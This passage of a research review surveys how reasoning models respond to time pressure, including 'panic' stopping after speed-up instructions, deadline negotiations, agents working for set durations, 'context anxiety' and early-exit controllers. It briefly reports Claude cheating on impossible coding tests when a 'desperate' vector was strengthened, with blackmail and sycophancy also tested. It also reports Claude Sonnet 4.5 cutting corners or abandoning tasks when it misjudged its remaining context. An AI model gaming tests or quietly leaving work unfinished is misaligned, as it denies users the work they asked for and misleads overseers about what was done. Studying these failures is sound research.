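Researchers could help answer this by adding a step to Wu and colleagues' experiment. At each cut point, before inserting the speed-up text, they could have GPT-OSS-20B give a short answer several times from the partial trace. Answers that mostly agree would suggest that the model had settled on a result. If it then stopped at once mainly on those traces, its stopping would depend partly on how complete the reasoning was, even if the result was sometimes wrong. If it stopped at once just as often when the answers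 varied, the instruction would override whatever information the model has about its progress.

### Does anything in the model resemble alarm?

The word "panic" suggests an emotional explanation, and some research is relevant to it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions and recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories. They used these recordings to calculate a vector for each emotion, a pattern of activity whose strength they could measure at any token. They could also strengthen or weaken the pattern, which is called steering.

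In one of their examples, late in a long programming session, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it had reached 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. The "desperate" vector became stronger at that point and the "happy" vector weaker. This is a single transcript, and Claude continued with the remaining tasks, which is not how a panicking model behaves. The "desperate" vector also makes the word "urgent" more likely, so it might activate on almost any mention of urgency.

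The steering experiments are stronger evidence that these vectors affect behaviour. On programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass, Claude cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers suppressed the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they strengthened it. Its text could look calm while it cheated, so the composed tone of GPT-OSS's lottery answer doesn't rule out something similar. Sofroniew and colleagues also tested steering on blackmail and on excessive agreement with users, but not on the length of reasoning. They stress that their results don't imply that the model feels anything.

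The emotional explanation of panic is therefore untested. To test it, researchers could calculate the same kinds of vectors for GPT-OSS-20B, then give it the speed-up instruction while strengthening "calm" or weakening "desperate". They would also need to steer with an unrelated vector of the same strength, because any large disturbance to a model's internal activity might change when it stops.

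## What happens when the deadline is real?

An instruction to hurry sets no deadline, so a model isn't penalized for ignoring it, and tests like those of Wu and colleagues mostly show the harm of stopping too soon. When a late answer gets no credit, reasoning too long can do just as much harm, and in several experiments it was the more common failure.

### Negotiating against a clock

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer, one as the manager and one as the candidate. The copies had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree on terms such as salary, signing bonus, vacation days and start date. Each had a private table of what every option was worth to it, and could accept an offer, make another or walk away. The researchers counted the time a person would take to say each message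 at 150 words a minute, plus the time the model spent reasoning.

When the researchers stated the time limit once, at the start, GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, closed only 12 of 300 deals (4%). When every incoming message also showed the seconds left, it closed 97 of 300 (32%). The countdown barely changed the offers, but it made the odds of the model accepting an offer of a given value more than six times as high.

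With a limit of five messages and no clock, the model reached agreement 99% of the time. The timed negotiations without a countdown lasted 6.7 messages on average, so most were probably long enough to reach a deal, but the model kept bargaining until time ran out.

A vague reminder in each message, "Deadline approaching-act with urgency", worked even better than the countdown. The researchers suggest that models have less trouble knowing the time than using it to make a decision. A model that reads "137 seconds left" still has to work out that only three or four more messages will fit, so it should accept a decent offer now. With the reminder, the model can skip that step and simply follow the instruction to hurry. The reminder also appeared from the first message, when the countdown still showed several minutes and gave little reason to hurry.

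But the reminder contains no information about time, so it would presumably push the model to settle just as quickly with an hour left. The speed-up instruction on AIME has a similar problem. The reminder works here because hurrying was the right policy throughout.

In follow-up tests, the researchers repeated the original limit in every message, but not the time remaining. This raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's rate from 2.3% to 6.7%, compared with 23.0% for a countdown, so forgetting the deadline explains only a small part of the failure. Telling the model to estimate the elapsed time on its own raised the rate much more, from 1.7% to 35.7%. The same advice didn't help GPT-5-mini. When the researchers stopped counting speaking time against the limit, its rate with a 240-second limit was 98% without the advice and 21% with it, perhaps because estimating took too long.

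### Why some reasoning models closed almost no deals

Results varied enormously between models:

| Model | Deals closed, limit stated once | Deals closed, countdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (no reasoning) | 44.7% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 31.3% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.0% | 3.0% |
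| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0.0% | 3.7% |

With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B wrote about 2,500 reasoning tokens before each message, ran out of time after very few turns, and missed nearly every deal as a result. On AIME, not cutting its reasoning short had protected its accuracy. GPT-5 wrote about 1,800 reasoning tokens before each message and managed only 2.5 messages per negotiation.

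Long reasoning isn't the whole explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed no deals even with reasoning off, and GPT-5.1-chat-latest used only about 65 reasoning tokens per message. Sehgal and colleagues suspect that Claude was poor at this negotiation, in which case its results are weak evidence of how it handles time. In a second, harder scenario, GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed at most 5% of deals even with a countdown.

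### Finding a bomb before it explodes

In Wang and colleagues' bomb-search game, reasoning uses up the model's time. The model has 300 seconds and moves one square at a time through an eight-by-eight grid with walls. After each move, it learns the bomb's direction and distance and how many seconds remain. Each token it writes takes a fixed fraction of a second. The researchers set that fraction separately for each model so that naturally wordy models weren't at a disadvantage.

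Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B wrote less per move as the time ran down. Their output stayed steady in an untimed version, where they hunted for treasure instead, so the shortening probably was a response to the clock. But the clock also made all four models write more per move on average:

| Model | Tokens per move, no clock | With clock | With clock, moving bomb | Ran out of time, fixed bomb | Ran out of time, moving bomb |
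|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 238 | 287 | 260 | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 60 | 64 | 68 | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek 70B | 580 | 673 | 660 | 6% | 24% |
| QwQ-32B | 2,472 | 2,624 | 2,646 | 4% | 10% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the extra tokens to the clock, which gives the model one more thing to reason about. They say the time-outs happen mainly because the model doesn't shorten its reasoning enough.

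The version with a fixed bomb put little time pressure on the model. At the published rates, a model that reasoned at its usual length could make between 24 and 30 moves in 300 seconds, but the game ended after 20. The deadline mattered much more in the harder version, which allowed 30 moves and made the model give up a move whenever it wanted to locate the bomb.

Mentioning the time pressure didn't ensure that a model finished in time. In the harder version, 93% of the DeepSeek model's reasoning texts mentioned urgency and 44% mentioned that shorter reasoning would save time, yet it ran out of time in 24 of 100 games. QwQ-32B remained the most successful model, finding the moving bomb in 90 games.

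### When the late answers are the good ones

Missing a deadline does the most harm when the late answers are the most valuable ones. Barazandeh and colleagues found this in their simulated laboratory, where the system rejects a sample if no answer arrives in time. They compared two modes of Claude Haiku 5.5, a fast mode without thinking and a thinking mode where the model chooses how much to reason.

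The researchers recorded one thinking-mode answer and one fast-mode answer for each of 1,200 decisions. The prompt allowed 60 seconds, and they checked afterwards which answers would have met a 2.1-second deadline. Only 45% of the thinking-mode answers would have met it, and 96.1% of those contained no thinking tokens. The thinking-mode answers that met the deadline gained an average of 0.051 points over rejecting the sample, while the late ones gained 0.251. Answers with more than 400 thinking tokens gained an average of 0.53, but all of them were late. With the 2.1-second deadline enforced, the thinking mode would have gained less than half as much as the fast mode.

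The usual way of reporting such results would hide this. Engineers often measure how many answers arrive on time and how good the answers are overall, but multiplying the two can overstate the benefit. In the paper's example, answers gain 0.2 on average and half are on time, so the product is 0.1. If the on-time answers gain only 0.05 and the late ones 0.35, the average is still 0.2, but the system receives just half of 0.05, or 0.025, which is a quarter of the product.

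In general, let t be the share of answers that arrive on time, and let v_on and v_late be the average gains of on-time and late answers. Assuming all the answers are valid, the product is t × [t × v_on + (1 − t) × v_late], while the system receives t × v_on. The difference is

t × (1 − t) × (v_late − v_on)

In the example, the product overstates the benefit by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075. For Haiku's thinking answers, the gap is about 0.050, because the product gives 0.073 and the actual benefit is 0.023. If late answers were worse than on-time ones, the product would understate the benefit instead.

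The pattern held on 300 new decisions, where late answers gained 0.206 and on-time answers gained 0.066. But thinking did slightly better than the fast mode this time, so it is uncertain which mode is better at 2.1 seconds. The result also doesn't prove that longer thinking improved the answers, because Haiku may have thought longest about samples where a good decision was worth most. Haiku hadn't ignored the 2.1-second deadline, since the prompt allowed 60 seconds. When the researchers put the 2.1-second limit in the prompt in a separate test, 45.5% of thinking answers were still late.

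The best model also depends on the deadline. On a set of decisions weighted towards hard ones, Claude Sonnet 5.5 without thinking scored 0.284 points per decision within 2.1 seconds, far more than Opus 5.5, but with ten seconds Opus was close to the best of the six configurations. Opus was most useful on hard decisions, where it got 88% right, but it was also slowest on them, with a median answer time of 7.8 seconds compared with 2.8 seconds on easy ones.

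A model that reasons for exactly the right number of tokens can still be late if the server is busy. When researchers ran Qwen3-8B on a single graphics chip and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56, answers produced with thinking were only slightly longer but took more than twice as long to arrive. The share that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. The researchers roughly estimate that the deadline left room for about 1,500 tokens on the quiet server and 600 on the busy one. A model has no access to the server's load, so it can't account for the smaller allowance.

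### Can agents work for a set time?

Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out longer tasks, can often look up the time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents to work on 222 tasks "for a full" stated period, from about a minute to 60 hours. The tasks included science questions, programming and automated research. Each agent tried every task at three durations, and the longest was typically 16 times the shortest. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code.

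| Agent | Within 5% of the requested time | Too short | Too long | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 12.1-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 5.0-fold |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 1.9-fold |

Fable overran 79% of the shortest requests, taking a median of 1.8 times as long as asked, and stopped early on 89% of the longest, after a median of 0.3 times the requested period. The researchers think Fable mostly takes as long as the task seems to need, whatever the user asks. When they ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code, the gap between the two models remained, so the surrounding software can't explain most of it.

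A clock that a model has to check doesn't help during a long stretch of uninterrupted reasoning. In one run, the researchers asked Fable to spend 75 seconds on a difficult question. It thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, started counting from there, and answered after 15 minutes.

Astra was impressively punctual, but it didn't always work the whole time. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, the agent put itself to sleep after it appeared to have finished. In another 74 it rechecked earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. For all three agents, asking for the longest working time produced the same score as asking for the shortest on nearly two thirds of tasks, and a better score on only about a quarter. Stopping early did sometimes matter. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked for 15 minutes of work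 and 100% when asked for an hour.

The agents were worse at predicting how long they would take if left alone. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol, and were mostly too high. They were good at estimating how long a finished run had taken when the transcript contained timestamps and similar clues. Without these clues, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.4.

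Asking an agent to fill an hour is different from requiring an answer within an hour. Each agent also ran each task only once per duration, and all three used maximum reasoning effort, which may have contributed to the overruns on short requests. Still, Astra's results show that a current model can follow a stated duration fairly closely when it has access to a clock.

### Wrapping up before the space runs out

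A coding agent can work for hours and gradually fill its context, and some agents have rushed to finish well before it was full. Developers call this "context anxiety". It is the closest thing to panic in everyday use, though it involves context space rather than time.

The best-known case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a built-in ability to track its available tokens, according to Anthropic. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reported in September 2025 that the model cut corners or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that its context was running out, even with plenty left (Fortune, 2025). The model's estimates of its remaining context were precise but too low, according to *The model that learned to worry*, fischerafael's newsletter post about Cognition's findings.

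The post also says that Cognition eliminated the early finishing by switching on a version of the model with room for a million tokens, while capping its use at 200,000. This is an informal version of the test proposed earlier, in which a speed-up instruction would state the number of tokens left. The usable space was still limited, but the model had reason to estimate that there was much more. A low estimate of the remaining space therefore probably caused this model to finish early. Cognition's fix doesn't show whether GPT-OSS-20B stops for the same reason.

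Anthropic saw the same behaviour in its long programming runs. Summarising the earlier conversation to free up space wasn't enough to stop it. The engineers had to end the session and start a new one with notes on the remaining work, which added cost and delay to every run.

Later models seem to do this less. Anthropic's engineers write in one post that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behaviour, and in another, *Scaling Managed Agents*, that it was gone and the fresh sessions had become "dead weight". They were observing their own company's models and gave no counts. The evidence for newer models is only indirect. *Working at the frontier*, a promotional article from Anthropic in 2026, describes how Cognition trusts Claude Fable 5 to work through the night, which would be difficult if the agent habitually quit early. Fable 5.1's short runs in the AgentTime experiment probably have a different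 cause, since it also ran over time when asked for short runs.

### Scoring both failures

Models tend to stop early when the text in front of them suggests an ending, such as a promise to deliver the solution without delay or a token budget that seems nearly used up. They overrun more often when the limit appeared only once, at the start, or when they reason for a long time without any sign of the time passing. These are tendencies across different models and tasks, and there are exceptions. The moving bomb caught models even though they saw a countdown before every move, and Astra kept good time with only a single instruction and a clock.

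A test that measures only one of these failures will favour models prone to the other. If it scores only accuracy after a speed-up instruction, a model can do well by ignoring the instruction, as Magistral largely did. Scoring only punctuality rewards a model that closes its trace at once. Haiku's fast mode met the 2.1-second deadline 98.8% of the time, although its decisions were much worse than the thinking mode's when time didn't matter. Barazandeh and colleagues avoid both problems by scoring whatever action the system takes at the deadline. The same could be done for AIME by giving GPT-OSS-20B a speed-up instruction and a token limit, counting late answers as wrong, and repeating the test with limits from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. Panic would then show up as accuracy that barely improves as the limit grows, and overrunning as a score near zero until the limit is very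 generous.

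## Can different wording or outside control prevent the loss?

Wu and colleagues tested a remedy for models that doubt a changed task, but none for models that panic when told to hurry. They leave new training and control methods to later work. Other researchers have built software that prolongs a model's reasoning or ends it once the answer stops changing. Some of this software might help, but they built it to improve accuracy or save tokens and did not test it on models told to hurry.

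### A sentence that vouches for the update

In one of Wu and colleagues' programming tasks, a jury gives each band a score from 0 to *y*, and an update then changes the minimum to 1. The model's reasoning mentioned the update but kept returning to the original statement and to the question of which range was right, although the system prompt included an instruction to expect updates. So the researchers added a few sentences after the update, written in the model's own voice, confirming that the update came from the user and ending with "Here's my updated reasoning process:".

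This guidance solved the problem on GSM8K and MATH-500. On AIME and LiveCodeBench it recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and Qwen3 remained fragile in programming. A paraphrase of the guidance worked about as well. The guidance addresses doubt about updates, a weakness that GPT-OSS barely has. Of the three main models, GPT-OSS showed the least doubt about updates and the most panic.

The variant that combined an update with a request for speed is more relevant to panic. Adding the request didn't lower accuracy further than the update alone, so a model can perhaps hurry and keep working if the inserted text leads into more reasoning. But this doesn't test a way to prevent panic, because the changed problem gave the model a reason to continue, and updates had already lowered accuracy on the harder tasks, so there was less accuracy left to lose.

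Wu and colleagues also compared putting an update inside the model's trace with sending it as a new user message. When the update included guidance, putting it in the trace worked slightly better, most noticeably for Magistral on GSM8K and MATH-500. Both guided versions did better than an update without guidance. Qwen3 and Magistral often got the format wrong after a new message, so the researchers accepted correct answers in any format, but the two models still scored fairly low. The difference may therefore come from the formatting errors as much as from the update being in the user's voice instead of the model's.

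This comparison covered only updates. If the user's message were a request for speed, closing the reasoning trace to insert it would cause the stop that the experiment is supposed to detect. Researchers would therefore have to check whether the model starts reasoning again.

Asking for terse reasoning from the start doesn't seem to prevent the loss either. Chain of Draft, which does this, made Qwen3-8B panic more often on AIME. It also didn't eliminate reasoning leakage. After a forced stop at 30% of the trace, answers were still 1.38 times their normal length on AIME and 6.27 times on LiveCodeBench.

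### Making the model continue

If a model closes its trace too soon, software can reopen it, as budget forcing does by adding the word "Wait". To counter panic, the software could step in only when the end-of-thinking marker appears within, say, 300 tokens of a speed-up instruction. In the lottery problem, GPT-OSS would then have had to continue after writing that it had all the elements it needed. It might have done the final division inside the trace, where it could have checked the result.

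In *Thinking Long, but Short*, Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) forced two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, to do extra rounds of reasoning on five benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond. They tested between two and 100 extra rounds, as well as a condition with no limit. Accuracy peaked at two extra rounds, with relative gains over normal reasoning, averaged across the benchmarks, of 6.9% for the smaller model and 9.0% for the larger one. With many more rounds, the models could become unstable and repeat themselves in loops.

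Metel and colleagues suspect that the models lose focus as repetitive and contradictory revisions accumulate. Their alternative keeps only the question, the original reasoning and the shortest extra round in the model's working memory. They chose the shortest because flawed reasoning tends to run long as the model tries to recover. With 100 or more rounds, the smaller model's gain settled at 13.7% and the larger one's stayed above 9.5%. Ordinary budget forcing took 29.4% longer than their method on the smaller model and 44.0% longer on the larger one. They ran each question only once per setting, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

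These experiments extended traces that the models had ended without being hurried. A trace that a hurried model ends early is usually missing more, so one extra round might help it more. "Wait" is an odd prompt for this, though, because it leads the model to reconsider what it has done, when it may need to take the next step. Asking the model to check everything again recovered some accuracy on traces that extra text had shortened, but those traces already contained a final answer. Each extra round also makes a user who asked for speed wait longer.

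### Stopping when the answer has settled

An early-exit controller can also save time without telling the model to hurry. This software monitors the model's reasoning and ends it when more reasoning seems unlikely to change the answer.

Much of a model's reasoning could be cut without lowering accuracy. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, cut reasoning traces from six models at many places and generated 16 answers from each. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after accuracy first reached its highest measured value, and answers from the full trace were 9.03 points less accurate than answers from that peak.

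Both figures probably exaggerate the opportunity, because the peak is the best of many noisy measurements. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly from every point in a trace. With 16 answers at each of 30 points, the best point will typically show about 75% accuracy by luck alone. Guan and colleagues treat their best possible stopping points as an ideal, and the public early-exit method they tested fell short of it.

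A real controller has to decide whether to stop without knowing the right answer. The controller in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) pauses the model at set points in its reasoning trace. At each point it copies the reasoning so far, adds a closing marker and the words "Final answer:", and has the model write a short provisional answer. If the answer looks settled, the controller returns it. If not, it discards the copy and the model resumes its original trace, unchanged.

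In one example, Darrell and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and Qwen3-32B has to find Allen's age in ten years. Allen is now 162 × 11/18 = 99, so the answer is 109. The full trace took 1,060 tokens:

| Reasoning tokens so far | Provisional answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 |
| 128 | 99 |
| 256 | 112 |
| 384 | 119 |
| 512 | 109 |
| 768 | 109 |
| 1,024 | 109 |

A controller that stopped as soon as two answers in a row agreed would return 99 after 128 tokens, an answer that leaves out the ten years. Requiring three in a row would give the right answer, but only after 1,024 tokens, which saves almost nothing. Dong and colleagues instead trained a small classifier to estimate whether stopping is safe. Its inputs are how much reasoning the model has done, the model's confidence in its current answer, how stable that answer has been, and how often words such as "wait" appear in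 the trace.

They count a question as lost if full reasoning gets it right and early stopping gets it wrong. Early stopping can also rescue a question by returning a right answer that the model would later have abandoned. So

drop in accuracy = share of questions lost − share rescued

and a limit on lost questions also limits the drop in accuracy. To keep the lost share below 5%, the operator first tries stopping rules on questions with known answers, starting with the most cautious and ending at the first one that fails. With 250 questions, a rule passes if it loses no more than six, because a rule that really loses 5% of questions would do that well only about 3% of the time.

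The researchers compared the classifier with a much simpler method, which cuts every trace at the same length. Both had to meet the 5% limit. These are the results for Qwen3-32B:

| Questions | Tokens saved, same cut for all | Tokens saved, classifier | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 33.6% | 50.6% | 96.8% | 93.9% |
| MATH-500 | 18.3% | 28.7% | 93.8% | 91.4% |
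| MMLU-Pro | 33.4% | 19.2% | 82.3% | 79.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4.7% | 19.2% | 63.0% | 62.3% |

The classifier saved more on mathematics and GPQA, but the simple cut was clearly better on MMLU-Pro. Across all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, their average savings were similar, at 22.7% for the classifier and 20.5% for the simple cut. When the researchers served Qwen3-8B with these controllers, response times also fell in proportion to the tokens.

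A controller's settings also have to suit the questions it receives. When the researchers tuned a controller on one benchmark and used it on another, it lost more than 5% of the questions in 18 of 44 pairings. Retuning on the new benchmark fixed this, but a service that receives both easy and hard questions can't rely on settings chosen for the easy ones.

Like provisional answers, a model's hidden states can signal when to stop. In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect from these states when the model's eventual answer has first appeared in the trace. The classifier makes a prediction at every token and stops the trace when most of the last ten predictions are to stop. This shortened traces by 14–55% on average across four benchmarks. The classifier is trained to detect the answer the model would have ended with, right or wrong, so the method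 is meant to preserve the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

### Two correct answers out of 768

Zheng and Chen's October 2026 controller, described in *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models*, offers unusually clean evidence of how much accuracy is lost when reasoning stops early. It works with Qwen3.5-4B on questions with a fixed list of options. The controller first reads the model's answer before any reasoning and decides whether reasoning is likely to improve it. If so, the model starts a reasoning trace, and at every fourth sentence the controller decides whether to check the answer while the model continues to write.

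Each check gives a probability for every option. The controller accepts the leading option if

1 − H(p) / log K ≥ 0.70

where K is the number of options and H(p) is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Suppose there are three options. If one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each, the left side is 0.64 and the model continues. At 95% and 2.5% each, it is 0.79 and the controller stops the trace.

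On 768 questions about logic, reading passages and science, stopping this way cut the average time by 34%, from 7.524 to 4.960 seconds. Correct answers fell from 654 to 652. In the comparison run, the controller made the same checks but never stopped a trace early, and it allowed at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning. The controller still saved 30% of the time compared with a version that skipped the intermediate checks.

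The two runs produced identical text up to each stop, so Zheng and Chen could check whether further reasoning would have changed the answer. The controller stopped 369 traces, and 25 of them gave wrong answers. In the run that continued, 23 of those 25 were still wrong and two were right. The experiments on panic lack this kind of comparison.

But these questions are multiple-choice and much easier to stop on than AIME problems. The comparison run also had a low token limit. With 2,048 tokens and no early stopping, the same model reached 87.1%, compared with 84.9% with the controller.

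Checking more often can also reduce accuracy, even when it saves time. When Zheng and Chen replaced their learned schedule with regular checks, the controller made 4.1 checks per question instead of 2.4. It finished 0.4 seconds sooner because it detected settled answers earlier, but it got nine fewer questions right.

### When the deadline comes first

Early exit can detect when further thinking is unnecessary, but it can't speed up the thinking a problem requires. If someone needed Allen's age after 256 tokens, even the best controller could return only the answer 112.

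This matters most for GPT-OSS-20B, the model most prone to stopping early when told to hurry. On AIME, Guan and colleagues found that it produced 34.4% of its thinking tokens after reaching peak accuracy, the smallest share of the six models, so on average it peaked about two thirds of the way through. A speed-up instruction at 30% will usually arrive well before that, when a good controller would still let the model continue.

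A controller could still help indirectly by shortening ordinary waits, which would give users fewer reasons to interrupt. It would also have a recent provisional answer ready at the deadline, and could warn the user if that answer had been changing. But if someone hurries the model halfway through a hard problem, when it is too late to choose low effort, the wording of the instruction may still matter a good deal.

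### A simple test of better wording

Wu and colleagues don't report trying a different speed-up instruction. The simplest experiment would reuse their AIME setup with GPT-OSS-20B, cut each trace at 30%, and continue it with one of several texts. One would be the original promise to deliver the solution without delay. Another would be an instruction to drop any alternative methods, finish the current calculation, and then answer. A third would be an instruction to work fast but do one quick check of the result before closing the trace. Some runs should continue with no inserted text, for comparison.

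Each wording would be tested in 960 runs, 16 on each of 60 problems. At the published panic rate of 30.5%, the original wording should produce about 293 abrupt stops. If naming the remaining steps lowered the rate to 20%, there would be about 100 fewer. That difference would be hard to explain by chance, since every wording starts from the same partial traces.

A test of new wording would have to measure accuracy and count tokens, including those in the answer, as well as abrupt stops, because a model could reduce abrupt stops by ignoring the request to hurry. Researchers could then match token counts, as Carlon and colleagues did, and compare each hurried run with the uninterrupted trace cut at the same length. The new wording would be worth using if it produced more accurate answers than the cut trace, since a user could match the cut trace's accuracy just by setting a token limit.

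## Can models be trained to use the time they have left?

Researchers have trained small models to meet limits stated in advance, to check a timer, and to act before a simulated world changes. This training greatly reduced the time the models wasted. Nobody knows yet whether it would prevent panic, because none of these studies measured how a model reacts when told to hurry partway through its reasoning.

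Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and software scores the attempts. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that scored well.

If the training score counts only correctness, training does not discourage long reasoning. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Engagement Process* with a tiny simulated agent that had to choose one of five ways to reason, where the slower ones were more accurate. After training in which reasoning took no time, the agent chose the slowest way on 93.6% of tasks, and once deadlines applied it missed 79.0% of them. When reasoning used up time during training, the agent chose the slowest way on only 21.2% of tasks and missed no deadlines. It succeeded on 46.7% of tasks, compared with 16.1% after the first kind of training.

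Counting only speed would reward instant answers, as it does in testing. Counting correct answers within one fixed limit is better but still leaves a gap, as these invented numbers show:

| Chance of a correct answer within | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stops after 1,500 tokens | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Always reasons for 7,000 tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% |
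| Uses the time available | 60% | 70% | 76% | 80% | 71.5% |

Training favours the last strategy, which uses the available time, only if it includes many different limits. Training with only the 2,000-token limit does not favour that strategy over the first, and training with only the 8,000-token limit does not favour it over the second.

### What a single limit teaches

Developers usually train reasoning models with a fixed token limit to save money. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, found that models can keep to this limit after training, even when they are allowed more tokens. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics with an 8k-token limit and gave no reward to attempts that hit the limit before finishing. Its accuracy on AIME problems with that limit rose from 9.2% to 50.4%, mainly because the original model rarely finished within it. With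 a 64k limit, though, the original model reached 78.8% and the trained one only 56.5%. The trained model's replies averaged only about 6,200 tokens across three training runs, compared with 27,300 for the original.

The researchers then varied the training:

| Training of Qwen3.5-4B | AIME accuracy, 8k tokens | AIME accuracy, 64k tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Cut-off attempts score zero | 50.4% | 56.5% |
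| Cut-off attempts don't count | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| Cut-off attempts have to give an answer | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Imitating its own short traces that ended naturally | 7.8% | 83.0% |
| Imitating traces cut at 4,096 tokens, followed by a correct answer | 18.5% | 40.4% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to panic. In both, the model learned from its own correct solutions, none with more than about 4,000 tokens of reasoning. In one case the reasoning had ended naturally, and in the other software had cut it off. Training on the cut traces roughly halved the model's accuracy with 64k tokens. An obvious remedy for panic is to train a model on examples in which its reasoning breaks off and a correct answer follows, but this could teach it to stop reasoning early even when nobody has asked it to.

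Early stopping doesn't seem to be the whole problem either. Zavidnyi and colleagues took a version trained with a 4k limit, removed its closing marker and answer, and added "Wait" up to four times. It wrote about 2,600 more tokens, but its AIME accuracy with a 64k limit didn't change. They conclude that training had compressed the reasoning itself, though "Wait" is too crude a prompt to establish that.

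The compression did little harm on tasks that need less reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, the version trained with an 8k limit lost 2.2 points when allowed 64k tokens, while its average reply shrank from 11,150 tokens to 4,560.

### Several limits, stated at the start

Li and colleagues tested whether a shorter token limit during training is enough to make a model aware of time. They trained three versions of Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems. Two were rewarded for any correct answer, with every attempt limited to 16,000 tokens for one version and 8,000 for the other. The third was rewarded only for correct answers that also fitted the limit requested for that problem, which was 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. Each request included a sentence about the time available, ranging from "Now time is urgent, please give me an answer immediately" to a promise of a lot of time.

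| Version of Qwen3-8B | Correct within 1,000 tokens | Correct within 8,000 tokens | Average length, 1,000 requested | Average length, 8,000 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.0% | 22.8% | 7,554 | 8,977 |
| Correctness only, 16,000 limit | 3.7% | 66.9% | 5,120 | 5,599 |
| Correctness only, 8,000 limit | 28.4% | 79.5% | 1,892 | 2,413 |
| Correct and within the requested limit | 73.3% | 78.3% | 472 | 1,124 |

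These lengths come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives 421 and 1,409 for the last row.

A shorter training limit made replies shorter in general, but it didn't teach the model to respond much to the limit requested. Rewarding answers that fitted the request taught it to do so, with little loss of accuracy. Counting all correct answers, however long, the last version got 76.5% right when told to answer immediately. The version trained only for correctness with the 8,000 limit got 78.6%, a difference well within the margin of error.

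But the model learned more about being brief than about using the time it had. With 8,000 tokens available, it used little more than 1,000 and was hardly more accurate than with a limit of 1,000. Each limit always came with the same sentence, so the model may also have learned to recognise the sentences instead of the limits. It averaged around 500 tokens under the two tighter limits and 1,000 to 1,100 under the two looser ones. A test with new wording and other limits, such as 3,000 tokens, would show how well the skill generalises.

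A second approach trains a model for token limits it doesn't know about. In *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model writes eight traces for each of 40,315 mathematics problems. Software cuts each trace at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, and a separately trained summariser writes four answers from each partial trace. One problem can yield 128 scored answers (8 × 4 × 4). The method compares each trace with others cut at the same limit, so a trace cut at 2,000 tokens doesn't score badly just for being less useful than one cut at 8,000. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) criticises training the summariser separately, because what it learns can't improve the reasoning.

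Since the cuts come after the model has finished writing, this training can't teach it how to respond to an instruction. It might still help the model lose less accuracy when it stops early after being told to hurry. If useful partial results appear earlier in the trace, a model that closes the trace at 30% has more of them to use in its answer.

The trainer also has to choose how often to use each limit. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026), which trains search agents with budget levels from 1 to 5, began by using every level equally often and then favoured those with the lowest accuracy. After about 50 training steps, it was using the tightest budget most often and the loosest least often. Favouring the weakest levels too heavily would come close to training with one tight limit.

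Developers can also tie the limits to an effort setting. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the setting determines how many tokens the model may use on each attempt, and an attempt that uses them all gets no reward for correctness. A separate penalty grows in proportion to length. On a set of coding tasks, this training widened the range of budgets over which more reasoning helped. Zavidnyi and colleagues found the opposite when they trained with one limit. Varying the limit may explain the difference, though the models and tasks also differed.

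### Learning to check the time

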